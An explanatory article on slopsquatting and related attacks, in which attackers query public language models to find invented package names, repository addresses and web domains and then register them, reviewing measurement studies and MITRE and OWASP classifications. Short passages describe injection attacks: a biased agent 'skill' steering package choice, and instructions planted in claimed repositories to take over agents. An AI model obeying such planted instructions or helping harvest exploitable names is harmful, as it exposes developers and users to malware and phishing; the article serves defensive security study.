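# How attackers can query public AI models to target the people who use them

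## Why a model's answers are useful to an attacker

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and most coding assistants, answer questions for very many people and tend to give similar answers to similar questions. Anyone can therefore ask a public model a question and get a fair idea of the answers other people receive. This helps an attacker when people act on those answers without checking them, because the attacker can find out in advance which software they are likely to install or which site they are likely to visit, and register that name first.

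In an example Durnas made up for *What is Slopsquatting?*, a developer asks a coding assistant for a linter, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The assistant offers to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) called unused-imports. The name sounds right, but the real tool is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and someone else had already claimed the shorter name and put malware behind it. The malicious package was real, and Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* lists it as one of 126 packages in a campaign that stole developers' credentials. The company discovered the campaign in October 2025. Koi Security is sure that the attacker picked names that AI models invent. Durnas says the names fit that pattern, but nobody can prove what the attacker had in mind. The name unused-imports is now under a security hold, so no one else can take it.

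### How a model comes to invent a name

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws a less likely token. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens.

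Suppose three possible continuations have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the model picks the most likely one 99.9 per cent of the time. At 1.5, that falls to about 52 per cent, and the other two become more likely. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and describes answers at the low end as consistent and repetitive. A low temperature makes a model more likely to repeat an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

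A model produces a package name by predicting a likely sequence of tokens, so the name may not match any real package. Nothing checks that the package exists unless someone has built a check into the product around the model. Models seem more likely to invent names where their training data has gaps. Durnas describes a colleague who asked a model how to connect a Node.js project to a database called OrientDB, which is feasible but uncommon and has no obvious package. The model made up some package names.

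Other invented package names come from a different programming language. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) reports that 8.7 per cent of the Python package names that models invented in one large study were real JavaScript packages. Stale training data, an early hypothesis, explains much less, since only 0.17 per cent of the invented names matched packages that had disappeared from the Python registry between 2020 and 2022.

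*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) calls an invented package name "induced" if the question contained it and the model treated it as real, and "natural" if the model produced the name without being given it. An attacker needs the natural kind, since ordinary users have no reason to ask for a package that does not exist.

### What registries and domain sellers check

A registry is a public store of installable packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Krishna and colleagues note that almost anybody can claim an unclaimed name in these stores. npm refuses names that are too similar to existing ones, but most invented names would pass this rule. Durnas argues that the rule does nothing against invented names because they resemble no real package. This is slightly too strong, since Gooding reports that 13 per cent of them were simple typos of real names.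 Below, a name is registrable if an outsider can claim it under the rules of the registry or the domain system.

An attacker who registers the package name can do harm as soon as a developer installs the package. Koi Security explains that npm automatically runs certain scripts during installation, without a prompt or warning, so the attacker's code may run before the developer has opened any of the package's files.

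Web domains are about as easy to get. Unit 42 describes registration under generic top-level domains such as .com as cheap and almost instant. A new domain also has no record, so filters that block sites for past abuse won't catch it until after the first people have visited.

### What an agent adds

With a chatbot, a person still reads the package name and types or pastes the command, and some people will look the package up first. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or installing software, and it can install a package without a person checking it. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as resolving packages programmatically, without a human glancing at the result and noticing a problem. Many coding agents ask for permission before they install anything, but users can turn this off, and a user who has just been offered a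 plausible name may well press "accept" anyway.

Agents also have to fill in details that users leave out. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied requests to copy a code repository from the hosting site GitHub. A repository's address consists of an owner and a project name, and people usually remember only the project name, so the agent must supply the owner. If the model guesses wrong and a stranger holds the guessed address, the agent fetches the stranger's code while the user believes it is fetching the well-known project.

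### Three conditions

A model's answer is useful to an attacker only if many users get the same answer, the model gives it repeatedly, and an outsider can take control of what the answer names or exploit it in some other way.

Many users get the same answer mainly because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, fully personalised models are expensive to train and uncommon. Attackers can therefore generally use the same model as honest programmers. Before committing to an attack, they can probe the model, which means querying it many times to learn which answers it gives its users. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, attackers can probe it on their own machines, where the developer can't see them. They also don't need to know exactly which product their victims use, because different models share some of their inventions (cross-model overlap), and Spira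 and colleagues found that inventions also carry over from a bare model into the coding assistants that companies build on it.

Recurrence is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same or a similar question again. It affects both how easily an attacker can find a name and how many users will see it. Suppose a name appears in a fifth of all answers to a common question, and each answer is an independent draw. Someone who asks twenty times has about a 1 per cent chance of missing it, and about two hundred of every thousand users who ask will see it. A name that appears once in ten thousand answers is hard to find and of little value to an attacker. The most valuable names are therefore also the easiest to discover, for attackers and defenders alike. Models seem to produce both names that recur often and names that rarely do. Gooding reports that when researchers repeated their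 questions ten times, 43 per cent of the invented names came back every time and 39 per cent never did.

Possession is where the kinds of answer differ most.

Package names almost automatically meet all three conditions, because registries give an unclaimed name to the first person who registers it. Repository addresses meet them if the invented owner's name is also unclaimed.

An attacker can exploit a web address in a model's answer only if the domain is unregistered. Models often invent a page or subdomain on an existing site, and an outsider cannot register either. Most of the dead addresses in Unit 42's study were of this kind.

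An attacker can exploit suggested passwords and settings without registering anything. If a model keeps suggesting the same few passwords, an attacker can try those first. If it keeps suggesting the same weak configuration, the attacker can look for machines that use it. The victim does not have to visit or install anything, but the attacker has to find an account or a machine whose owner took the suggestion. The model does not have to make a mistake either, since a password can follow every rule about length and symbols and still be a bad one because the model has given it to other people.

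General advice is the least useful kind of answer to an attacker. People who ask the same question about a purchase or an investment may well get the same recommendation, but an attacker who knows the recommendation gains only if there is something to own or prepare in the place where people who follow it end up, and often there isn't.

### Attacks that look similar

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models invent, so that people who follow the model's suggestion install the attacker's package. It developed from typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package. Durnas gives an example from 2017, when someone published crossenv to catch developers who wanted cross-env. Typosquatting relies on typing mistakes, so the names stay close to the original. Models can blend the names of two real packages or make up entirely new ones, which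 gives attackers far more names to use, and a reader cannot spot the error by comparing the spelling with that of the real package.

Dependency confusion relies on leaked package names. Companies keep internal packages on private registries, but if the names get out, an outsider can publish public packages under the same names, and some installation tools will prefer the public copies. The security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that this worked against more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. He had to search exposed files and error messages for each company's package names, whereas a slopsquatter gets names by asking a model.

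Other attacks change what the model says. An attacker can plant false documents in a collection that the model searches before it answers, which security researchers call RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning. An attacker can also slip instructions into the model's input. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hid a bias in a "skill", a file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads, and steered the agent towards a package they had chosen. They contrast this with the older approach, in which the attacker waits for the model to make a mistake on its own.

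An attacker can use a model's answers without altering the model or its training data. In a flowchart of slopsquatting published by USENIX, a computing association, the attacker acts only twice, first asking the model for code and then publishing a package under a name from the model's answer. Defences that look for tampering therefore have nothing to find until the attacker claims the name, and then a registry or domain seller holds the evidence, outside the AI company's systems.

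Spira and colleagues first queried models to learn which addresses the models invent, then claimed a resource at such an address and placed instructions for the agent inside it. Only the second step is an injection attack, but their success rates for taking over an agent depend on both steps.

### How the names for it arose

The first prominent public warning came on 6 June 2023 from Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber. Lanyado's post, *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023), called the technique "AI package hallucination" and distinguished it from typosquatting and similar attacks, which Lanyado considered suspicious-looking and already detectable. The post also demonstrated the technique with a harmless package. Lanyado returned to the subject in March 2024 at another company, Lasso Security. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* listed Google's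 Gemini alongside ChatGPT among the tools that attackers could use in this way. By early 2025 others had begun to react. Krishna and colleagues found a placeholder (a harmless package that keeps a name out of attackers' hands) on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Whoever wrote its description scolds the reader for not checking whether ChatGPT's code referred to a real package.

Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined the catchier word "slopsquatting" in April 2025. He was talking with Andrew Nesbitt, who runs a service that tracks open-source packages, about what registries could learn from their logs of requests for packages that do not exist. Nesbitt posted the word online, and Gooding's article of 8 April helped spread it.

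In 2026, Unit 42 gave the name "phantom squatting" to the same practice with web domains instead of packages. In July of that year, Spira and colleagues extended it to code repositories and agent skills under the name "adversarial HalluSquatting".

### How MITRE and OWASP classify it

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit, has included the technique since 12 March 2025, a few weeks before it got its popular name. The catalogue splits the technique into two entries. In the first, *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, adversaries prompt models and pick out the things in the answers that have no real-world source. The entry lists software packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names and e-mail addresses, so it covered web addresses a year before Unit 42 coined its term. It also notes that different models invent the same things.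 In the second, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the adversary creates the missing package, site or address and waits for a victim to use it.

In its July 2026 release, MITRE still grades both entries "Demonstrated" rather than the higher grade, "Realized". Koi Security and Unit 42 would presumably disagree, since both say criminals already use the technique. Durnas's point about intent makes the lower grade defensible, at least for packages.

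OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers slopsquatting in its 2025 list for language models under *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* rather than in a separate entry. In the entry's first example scenario, attackers try out popular coding assistants, note which non-existent packages come up often and publish malicious packages under those names. The same entry covers chatbots that give wrong medical or legal information with no attacker involved. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the edition that OWASP (2026) released in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the move to a new check against recorded incidents, which put misinformation near the top of the list although practitioners had voted it near the bottom. Invicti adds that models' outputs now drive tool calls and other actions, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong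 action. Because the category is so broad, its rise is only weak evidence about slopsquatting in particular.

OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents in December of that year, and it includes a category for supply-chain vulnerabilities. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* describes package-related scenarios, including some with invented names, for all ten of the list's categories.

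MITRE's definitions and OWASP's scenario both involve a model referring to something that does not exist. They do not cover predictable passwords or common but weak settings, because those do exist, even though an attacker could learn them from the model in the same way.

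## Measurements of invented package names

Researchers use roughly the same method to measure how often models invent package names. They ask a model a fixed set of programming questions, extract the package names from its answers and count a name as invented if it isn't in the package registry. Most studies report invented names as a share of all the names the model gave. Others report the share of answers that contain at least one invented name, and the two figures can differ a lot.

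### The first large study

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *We Have a Package for You!*, and most later studies reuse its questions or its method. Gooding's figures in the previous section come from this paper. It appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest.

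Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. The researchers took the 20 most upvoted questions under each of 240 topic tags, once for 2023 and once for all earlier years. For the other half, they had a language model write a coding task from the description of each of the most downloaded packages. This gave about 19,200 questions for Python and as many for JavaScript. Fourteen models answered both sets and two specialised models answered only the Python set, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

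Extracting the package names is difficult because import statements, which Python and JavaScript programs use to load outside code, name modules rather than packages. A module is a unit of code inside a package, and its name may differ from the package's. Python programmers install beautifulsoup4, for example, but write "import bs4". Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements. They collected names from install commands, which appeared in only 7 per cent of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages it needed, and separately asked which packages the original task called for. A user whose program fails because a package is missing might well ask the model which packages to install. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

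The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7 per cent) did not exist. They invented 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2 per cent of their package names on average, and the open-weight models 21.7 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. The lowest rate for an open-weight model was 13.63 per cent, from a small DeepSeek model. These are minimum rates, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have passed as real.

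Lanyado had earlier measured rates of 24.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 22.2 per cent for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76 and 4.05 per cent for the same models. Differences in the questions and the counting method presumably explain much of the gap, so percentages from different studies may not be directly comparable.

Models invented more package names at higher temperatures, but for OpenAI's models the rate rose only slightly between 0 and 1, the range most products use. At the maximum of 2, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8 per cent of its package names and GPT-4 invented 8.9 per cent. The rate was also about 10 per cent higher on average for questions about recent topics, which fits the idea that models invent names where their training data has gaps.

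The test of repeated questions matters more to an attacker than any of these rates. Spracklen and colleagues randomly picked 500 questions that had drawn out an invented name and put each one to the same model ten more times. They used four models and tested only Python. As mentioned earlier, 43 per cent of the names came back every time and 39 per cent never did. Another figure from the test is that 58 per cent came back more than once, so hardly any came back exactly once.

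The sample favours names that a model repeats often, because a name it gives every time is far more likely to turn up in the first round, and so enter the retest, than a name it gives once in a hundred tries. An attacker who probes a model will get the same bias, so the 43 per cent figure describes what an attacker would find better than it describes everything a model might invent. The test also repeated each question word for word, whereas real users phrase their questions differently.

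### The same questions in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one from each model per question. Churilov revised the paper heavily in November 2026. Earlier versions reported rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent, 127 names that all five models invented and 53 names that an outsider could register. People still quote those figures, but the fourth version replaces them. Everything below comes from the fourth version.

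The table gives Churilov's rates in per cent. The two columns on the right split the rate per package mention by programming language.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 |
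| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. It gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its ranking on either measure means little. The differences in the per-mention rate between GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not statistically significant.

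All five models fall between the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, is now among the commercial ones. Churilov concludes that the gap between open and closed models has disappeared at the frontier, but adds that smaller open models may still do as badly as those of 2024.

I would put less weight on the finding that the best rate has not moved in two years.

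Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, which may well lead them to invent more names. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented names. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, and stronger ones have been released since.

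Pooled over the five models, about 5 per cent of package mentions were invented names when a language model had written the tasks, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests that the model-written tasks differ from what the models saw in training. Those tasks also start from a package description, so they tend to call for a package, while many Stack Overflow questions need no outside package.

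### How 1,394 inventions became 1,098

Such a study can easily overcount invented names, as the corrections in Churilov's fourth version show. Earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025. For the fourth version, Churilov looked up every candidate name on the live registries in November 2026, by two methods and in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also checked whether each existing package was already there when the model named it.

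For Claude Haiku 4.5, the earlier versions had counted 1,394 mentions of invented names. Churilov removed 296 of them:

- 189 were import names of real packages, like bs4 above. The code was correct, and only the module's name differed from the package's.
- 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model gave the name. The old lists were simply out of date.
- 44 were strings that the registry would reject, for example because they contain a space. No attacker could register them.
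- 11 were cases where the checks could not settle whether the name existed at the time.
- 1 was a spelling variant of an existing package.

That left 1,098 mentions, and the rate fell from 4.62 to 3.63 per cent. An import name still counted if the model had told a user to install it at least once, because the install command fetches whatever package is registered under that exact name.

Churilov also dropped about a fifth of the other four models' supposed inventions. Across all five models, 906 of the 1,592 dropped mentions were import names. These came from only 54 different names, so a few popular packages with awkward import names can distort a whole study.

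*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a different error of the same kind. The modules in Python's standard library, which comes with every installation, do not appear on PyPI, so a study that checks only PyPI will count them as inventions. In tests of eight small models at ordinary settings, this mistake raised the Python rate from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent, and in one configuration it added 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found no cases.

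The size of the error in older rates depends on how each study extracted and checked its package names, so it would be wrong to take a fifth off all of them. Spracklen and colleagues did not read import statements, so Churilov's largest correction does not apply to their results. If a model answers a request for packages with a module's name, a user may well try to install it, so it is reasonable to count that name as invented. Studies that rely on import statements or old package lists deserve more suspicion.

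### Names that several models invent

A name that several models invent is more useful to an attacker, because registering it once can reach the users of all those models. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the distinct invented names each came from only one of their 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same family.

Churilov measured cross-model overlap for each pair of models by dividing the number of invented names they share by the number that either invented. The average is 0.219, so two models that invent equally many names would share about 36 per cent of them. The overlap was highest between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.342, or 344 of 1,005 names. Churilov can't tell whether this comes from shared training data or similar naming habits.

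All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up under 5 per cent of the 2,282 different invented names in the study but 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. On average, each model gave each of the 104 names about five times in nearly 40,000 answers. The questions cover almost every field of programming, so a name that is rare overall could still be common in answers to the few questions that call for it.

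Attackers can register only some of these names. Four of the JavaScript names are in a part of npm reserved for the Ember.js project, where outsiders cannot publish. The security company Socket judged that the other twelve could be registered. For Python, the PyPI security team found 41 registrable names on Churilov's earlier list but did not say which, so nobody has published a total for the corrected list.

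Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package. Only 13 per cent of the invented names of 2024 were within two characters of a real one. The names that spread across models may therefore look more like typing errors than most invented names do, but with about five million names registered on the two sites, a near match can also be a coincidence.

The measurement error also distorted the shared list the most. Import names made up about 2 per cent of the Python names that Churilov had originally suspected of being invented, but 26 of the 121 that all five models had supposedly invented. This makes sense, because every model had learned the same correct import statements. Older claims that different models invent the same names may therefore be less reliable than older claims about how many names they invent.

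### Python, JavaScript and Rust

Spracklen and colleagues found a higher rate of invented names in JavaScript (21.3 per cent) than in Python (15.8 per cent). In Churilov's tests, however, every model invented names more often in Python. Churilov tentatively suggests that newer models have learned npm's simple naming style better than Python's mixture of styles.

Part of the reversal may come from taking package names from import statements. Krishna and colleagues also did this, and had already found Python worse in models from 2024. JavaScript code normally imports a package under its own name, so confusion between modules and packages mostly inflates the Python figures. Djire and colleagues instead had small models list package names directly, and JavaScript was slightly worse again, at 28 per cent against 25 for Python when all eight models are pooled. Churilov removed a list of common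 import names and still found Python worse, so the method is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. But the list covers only about 1,157 import names, and rarer ones still count as invented packages.

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models on Python, JavaScript and Rust. They combined seven ways of phrasing a request with 13 tasks and asked each combination five times, which gave 455 answers per model in each language. The share of answers with at least one invented package name ranged from 0.22 per cent, or one answer in 455, to 46.15 per cent. It averaged 14.7 per cent for JavaScript, 23.1 per cent for Python and 24.7 per cent for Rust.

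The questions may partly explain these high figures. One phrasing requires five libraries for the task, whether or not five exist. Most of the tasks concern real and current technology, but about three of the 13 involve old or obscure products, and one calls for a table in a database that does not seem to exist. The study is better for comparing models than for estimating what a typical user sees. Larger models and those with higher scores on HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability, generally invented fewer names.

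*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026), a later study of Rust, found no such advantage for size. It gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Of the 48,494 references to crates, as Rust packages are called, 22.2 per cent were to crates that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16.2 per cent, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 26.9 per cent. However, 45 per cent of all these errors were incorrect references to parts of Rust's standard library. Without them, the overall rate would be roughly 12 per cent.

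Models agreed much more on the misused library parts, where the average overlap between pairs of models was 0.44, than on the made-up crates, where it was 0.16. About three quarters of the made-up names came from a single model. Rust also gives users some protection, because naming a crate in the program's code does not download it. The developer or the coding tool must first list it in a separate file. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an early sign of trouble and do not claim that each error could have led to an installation.

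### Small models on people's own machines

Many developers run small open-weight models on their own computers, for privacy or to save money. The low rates of invented package names in frontier models do not apply to these developers.

Djire and colleagues tested eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. Even after the correction for standard libraries, the models invented between 16.1 per cent (Mistral 7B) and 47.9 per cent (the smallest Qwen 2.5) of the packages they listed. Within a model family, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. The highest rate is partly due to very long lists, in which Qwen tended to invent many names. Averaged question by question, its rate was 30 per cent.

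Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that checks the package names a model gives and prompts it to try again if any look wrong. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 300 Python requests they wrote themselves. On routine work such as data processing, the model still gave a flagged name after its retry in 0 to 10 per cent of cases. On requests designed to make it invent a package, the figure was 40 to 73 per cent. An average over all 300 requests would mostly reflect how many requests of the second kind they chose to include.

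Their tool flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7 per cent, but only about half of those, or about 11 per cent of all the names, were missing from PyPI. The tool flagged the rest because they had no listed maintainer or no link to a code repository. These could be malicious lookalikes or small but honest projects, and Raj and Sahu have not inspected them all. The import name of a popular image library accounts for 36 of the 90 or so flags on existing packages. Even the 11 per cent figure includes answers from a larger Llama model, which received only the requests that the first model had failed.

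The first version of the tool reported failure on 79 per cent of requests. It was mistaking ordinary English words for packages, and one tester noticed that it had flagged "and". After the authors fixed the extraction, added a short list of import names and updated a software library, the failure rate fell to about 30 per cent with the same language model. The three versions ran on sets of requests that only partly overlapped, but the drop is large enough to show that the measuring tool can account for much of a reported rate.

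### Coding agents

Most of these tests use a model that answers once and cannot look anything up. Coding agents can search the web, read documentation and detect failed installations, so they ought to invent fewer package names, but there is little evidence on whether they do.

In May 2025 the security company Trend Micro generated 100 web-programming tasks and gave them to 11 models. Park's *Slopsquatting* reports that most answers contained no invented names, but answers occasionally contained two to four when a task called for several new libraries at once. Park then manually ran the ten tasks with the most errors through three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Cursor had extra tools for searching the web and finding current documentation. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models had, and Cursor did best, but all three still invented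 some.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Anyone who picks the ten worst results out of 100 and repeats those tasks should expect fewer errors the second time, even from the same model, because some of the worst results were bad luck.

The tasks were also unusually adversarial. Their instructions required libraries created within the past year, and some tasks named libraries that did not exist. Park prints five tasks with the 11 packages that the agents failed to find, and eight of those names were already in the tasks. Krishna and colleagues would call these eight induced inventions, which are of little use to an attacker. The test shows that an agent with web access may accept a false package name from its user, but it gives little evidence of how often today's agents invent names themselves.

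### What the rates leave out

The number of people an attacker could reach with an invented package name depends on how many users ask a question that can elicit the name, how often the model then gives it, and how many of the users who receive it install the package. The studies above measure only how often the model gives the name, and only for questions that researchers chose.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask each question. Spracklen and colleagues gave every question equal weight, as did Churilov. A single popular question that reliably produces an invented name could expose more people than thousands of obscure ones, yet it would barely change the overall rate. Both studies also sent their questions directly to the models, without the search tools, company instructions and earlier conversation that shape answers in a real product. Those additions could raise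 or lower the rate.

An invented name in an answer has an effect only if someone tries to install it, and the attempt fails while the name is unregistered. The user may then look for the right package, or ask the model again and get another name. The installation can succeed only after someone has registered the name, and Churilov found that this had happened to about 1 per cent of the invented names within roughly six months. A rate of 4 per cent therefore does not mean that 4 per cent of users or installations are at risk. To count real installations, researchers need either a package published under an invented name or the registry's download records.

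## Measurements of wrong web addresses

An outsider can claim an invented web address only if its domain is unregistered. In the address accounts.example.com/login, the domain is example.com, the subdomain is accounts.example.com and the path is /login. Whoever holds the domain decides which subdomains and paths exist.

If a model invents a path or subdomain on a bank's real domain, the user normally gets an error, but if it invents the domain itself, whoever registers that domain can set up the exact subdomain and page the model recommends.

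Some sites, such as Google Sites, let the public create pages under the site's own domain, so an outsider may be able to claim an invented address there without buying anything.

### Login pages from memory

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reported an early measurement in July 2025. Netcraft, a company that detects fraudulent websites and gets them taken down, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and other industries. It phrased the questions plainly, like a customer who had lost a bookmark or wanted to confirm the official site. The models had no web search, so they answered from memory.

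Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (a hostname is a domain together with any subdomain). These lay on 97 domains:

- 64 domains belonged to the right brand.
- 28 were unregistered, parked or without content. A parked domain has an owner who isn't using it for a real site.
- 5 belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses.

The brands therefore did not control 33 of the 97 domains, or 34 per cent. Netcraft's opening paragraph mistakenly gives this figure as a share of the 131 hostnames. It also concludes that more than one in three users could land on a site that the brand doesn't own. This does not follow, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If ten people ask about the same bank, and eight get the right domain while the other two each get a different wrong one, two of the three domains counted are wrong, but only two of the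 ten people are misled. Models tend to repeat the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so the share of wrong answers in Netcraft's test was probably well below a third.

An attacker could not have registered all 28 inactive domains, because some were parked and already belonged to someone. Netcraft does not say how many were parked.

Netcraft reports that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global brands, and suggests that this is because they appear less often in training data. It gives no figures by brand size, but a later academic test suggests a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. Without web search, the share of listed domains that belonged to the brand ranged from 54 to 82 per cent across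 the models. Several models made no mistakes on Adobe or Amazon, whose many domains are well documented. The scores were much lower for Fastly (32 per cent), Roblox (34) and TikTok (46). Since TikTok is well known, the amount of public text about a brand's domains may matter more than its fame.

Requiring exactly 50 domains also leads a model to make some up once it has run out of real ones. A customer's request for one login page doesn't have this effect, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

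The GPT-4.1 models are several generations old, and most people who ask a chatbot for a login page today use a product that can search the web. Netcraft's 34 per cent is therefore best read as a measure of how one family of models answered from training data in 2025.

### Unit 42's 2.1 million addresses

The largest count comes from Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026. It covers 913 brands in sectors from banking and health care to government and gambling. An AI agent researched each brand's products, customer portals and developer resources, then wrote realistic prompts that exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. After filtering out prompts that were too similar, Unit 42 had 685,339 left, about 750 per brand.

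Unit 42 put them to two models at three temperatures. It doesn't name the models, but describes them as small, low-cost versions from two major providers, released in April and June 2025. The models' answers contained 2.1 million different web addresses. Of these, 809,455 (37.28 per cent) did not resolve, so they led to no working site. Threat databases had already flagged 13,229 (0.61 per cent) as malicious, two thirds of them for spreading malware and a sixth for phishing. A further 1.9 per cent counted as high-risk, a group made up of parked domains, adult sites and pages with too little content to judge.

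The April model's addresses failed to resolve 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for the June model. Their shares of malicious addresses were nearly the same, at 0.64 and 0.56 per cent respectively.

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users see wrong addresses. Netcraft asked for pages that exist, as a customer would. Unit 42 set out to provoke errors, as an attacker might, and its published examples concern specialised pages that few customers would look for. It also discarded every answer that contained no address or in which the model said it didn't know, so a model that says this nine times out of ten could have the same error rate as one that always guesses. Like Netcraft, Unit 42 counted each distinct address once, so a correct address that came up a thousand times counts the same as a wrong one that came up once.

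The choice of cheap models is defensible, because many automated services use them. But the results provide little evidence about the larger models behind the leading chatbots, and none about products that look up an address before giving it.

Both companies also sell protection against the problem they measured. Unit 42's parent, Palo Alto Networks, advertises its web filters in the same post, and Netcraft's post ends by promoting its detection and takedown services. This interest may help explain why Netcraft turned a share of domains into a share of users, but it is no reason to think the counts are false. Outsiders can't easily repeat either test, since Netcraft does not list its brands and Unit 42 withholds the domains and the models' names. Withholding the domains is sensible because a public list of unregistered ones would save attackers the work of probing.

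### How many of the dead addresses an outsider could claim

Unit 42 sorts the 809,455 dead addresses by the part that the model invented:

| Invented part | Share of dead addresses | Can an outsider claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Path on an existing site | 49.7% | No, except on sites where the public can create pages |
| Subdomain of an existing domain | 39.5% | No, except on sites that hand out subdomains |
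| Whole domain | 10.8% | Yes, by registering it |

On this reading, only about 87,630 of the dead addresses are useful to an attacker. But Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which it found by taking the domain from each dead address and checking whether anyone had registered it. Each address contains only one domain, so 87,630 addresses can't yield 250,000 domains, and the post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

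The most likely explanation is that the three labels describe the form of the address rather than which part was missing. An address with an invented path on an invented domain would then count as a path error. Unit 42's method supports this explanation because it tested addresses with DNS lookups, which find a hostname's network location and ignore the path. A made-up page on a live site would therefore pass the test. One of the post's cases also fits, since the models had added a subdomain to an unregistered domain.

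If the 250,000 figure is right, at least 31 per cent of the dead addresses, and perhaps many more, are on domains that an outsider could have registered. The 10.8 per cent figure would then be far too low a measure of what attackers can use.

The June model had a lower overall error rate than the April model but seems to have invented more registrable domains. Unit 42 labelled 20 per cent of the June model's dead addresses as cases where the whole domain was invented. Based on the published totals, that is roughly 55,000 addresses, compared with about 33,000 for the April model. The doubt about Unit 42's labels also applies to these estimates.

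Registering all 250,000 domains would take about 2.5 million dollars a year in fees alone, at around ten dollars each, whereas publishing a package on PyPI or npm is free. An attacker therefore needs to find the few domains that models will give to many users. To identify these, Unit 42 ranks domains by whether a model still gives them at a low temperature and whether both models give them. One domain that criminals later registered had appeared in five of the six combinations of model and temperature. But Unit 42 publishes no overall rate for either measure, so its results can't be compared with the finding that 43 per cent of invented package names came back every time. Most of the 250,000 could be names that a model gave once and would rarely give again.

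### Live phishing pages and web search

Netcraft's 2025 post also describes a case in which the AI search engine Perplexity linked to an existing phishing page rather than inventing an address. When asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, Perplexity put the phishing page at the top of its links and the real site further down. An attacker had built the page, a convincing copy of the bank's site, on Google Sites, which hosts pages for free. Fox News blamed the abuse of Google Sites and a lack of vetting of search results rather than Perplexity's underlying model.

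This attack only required the search tool to pick up a page that already existed, much as scammers have long tried to get their pages into ordinary search results. The attacker did not have to predict a model's answer, and checking that the address existed would not have helped the user.

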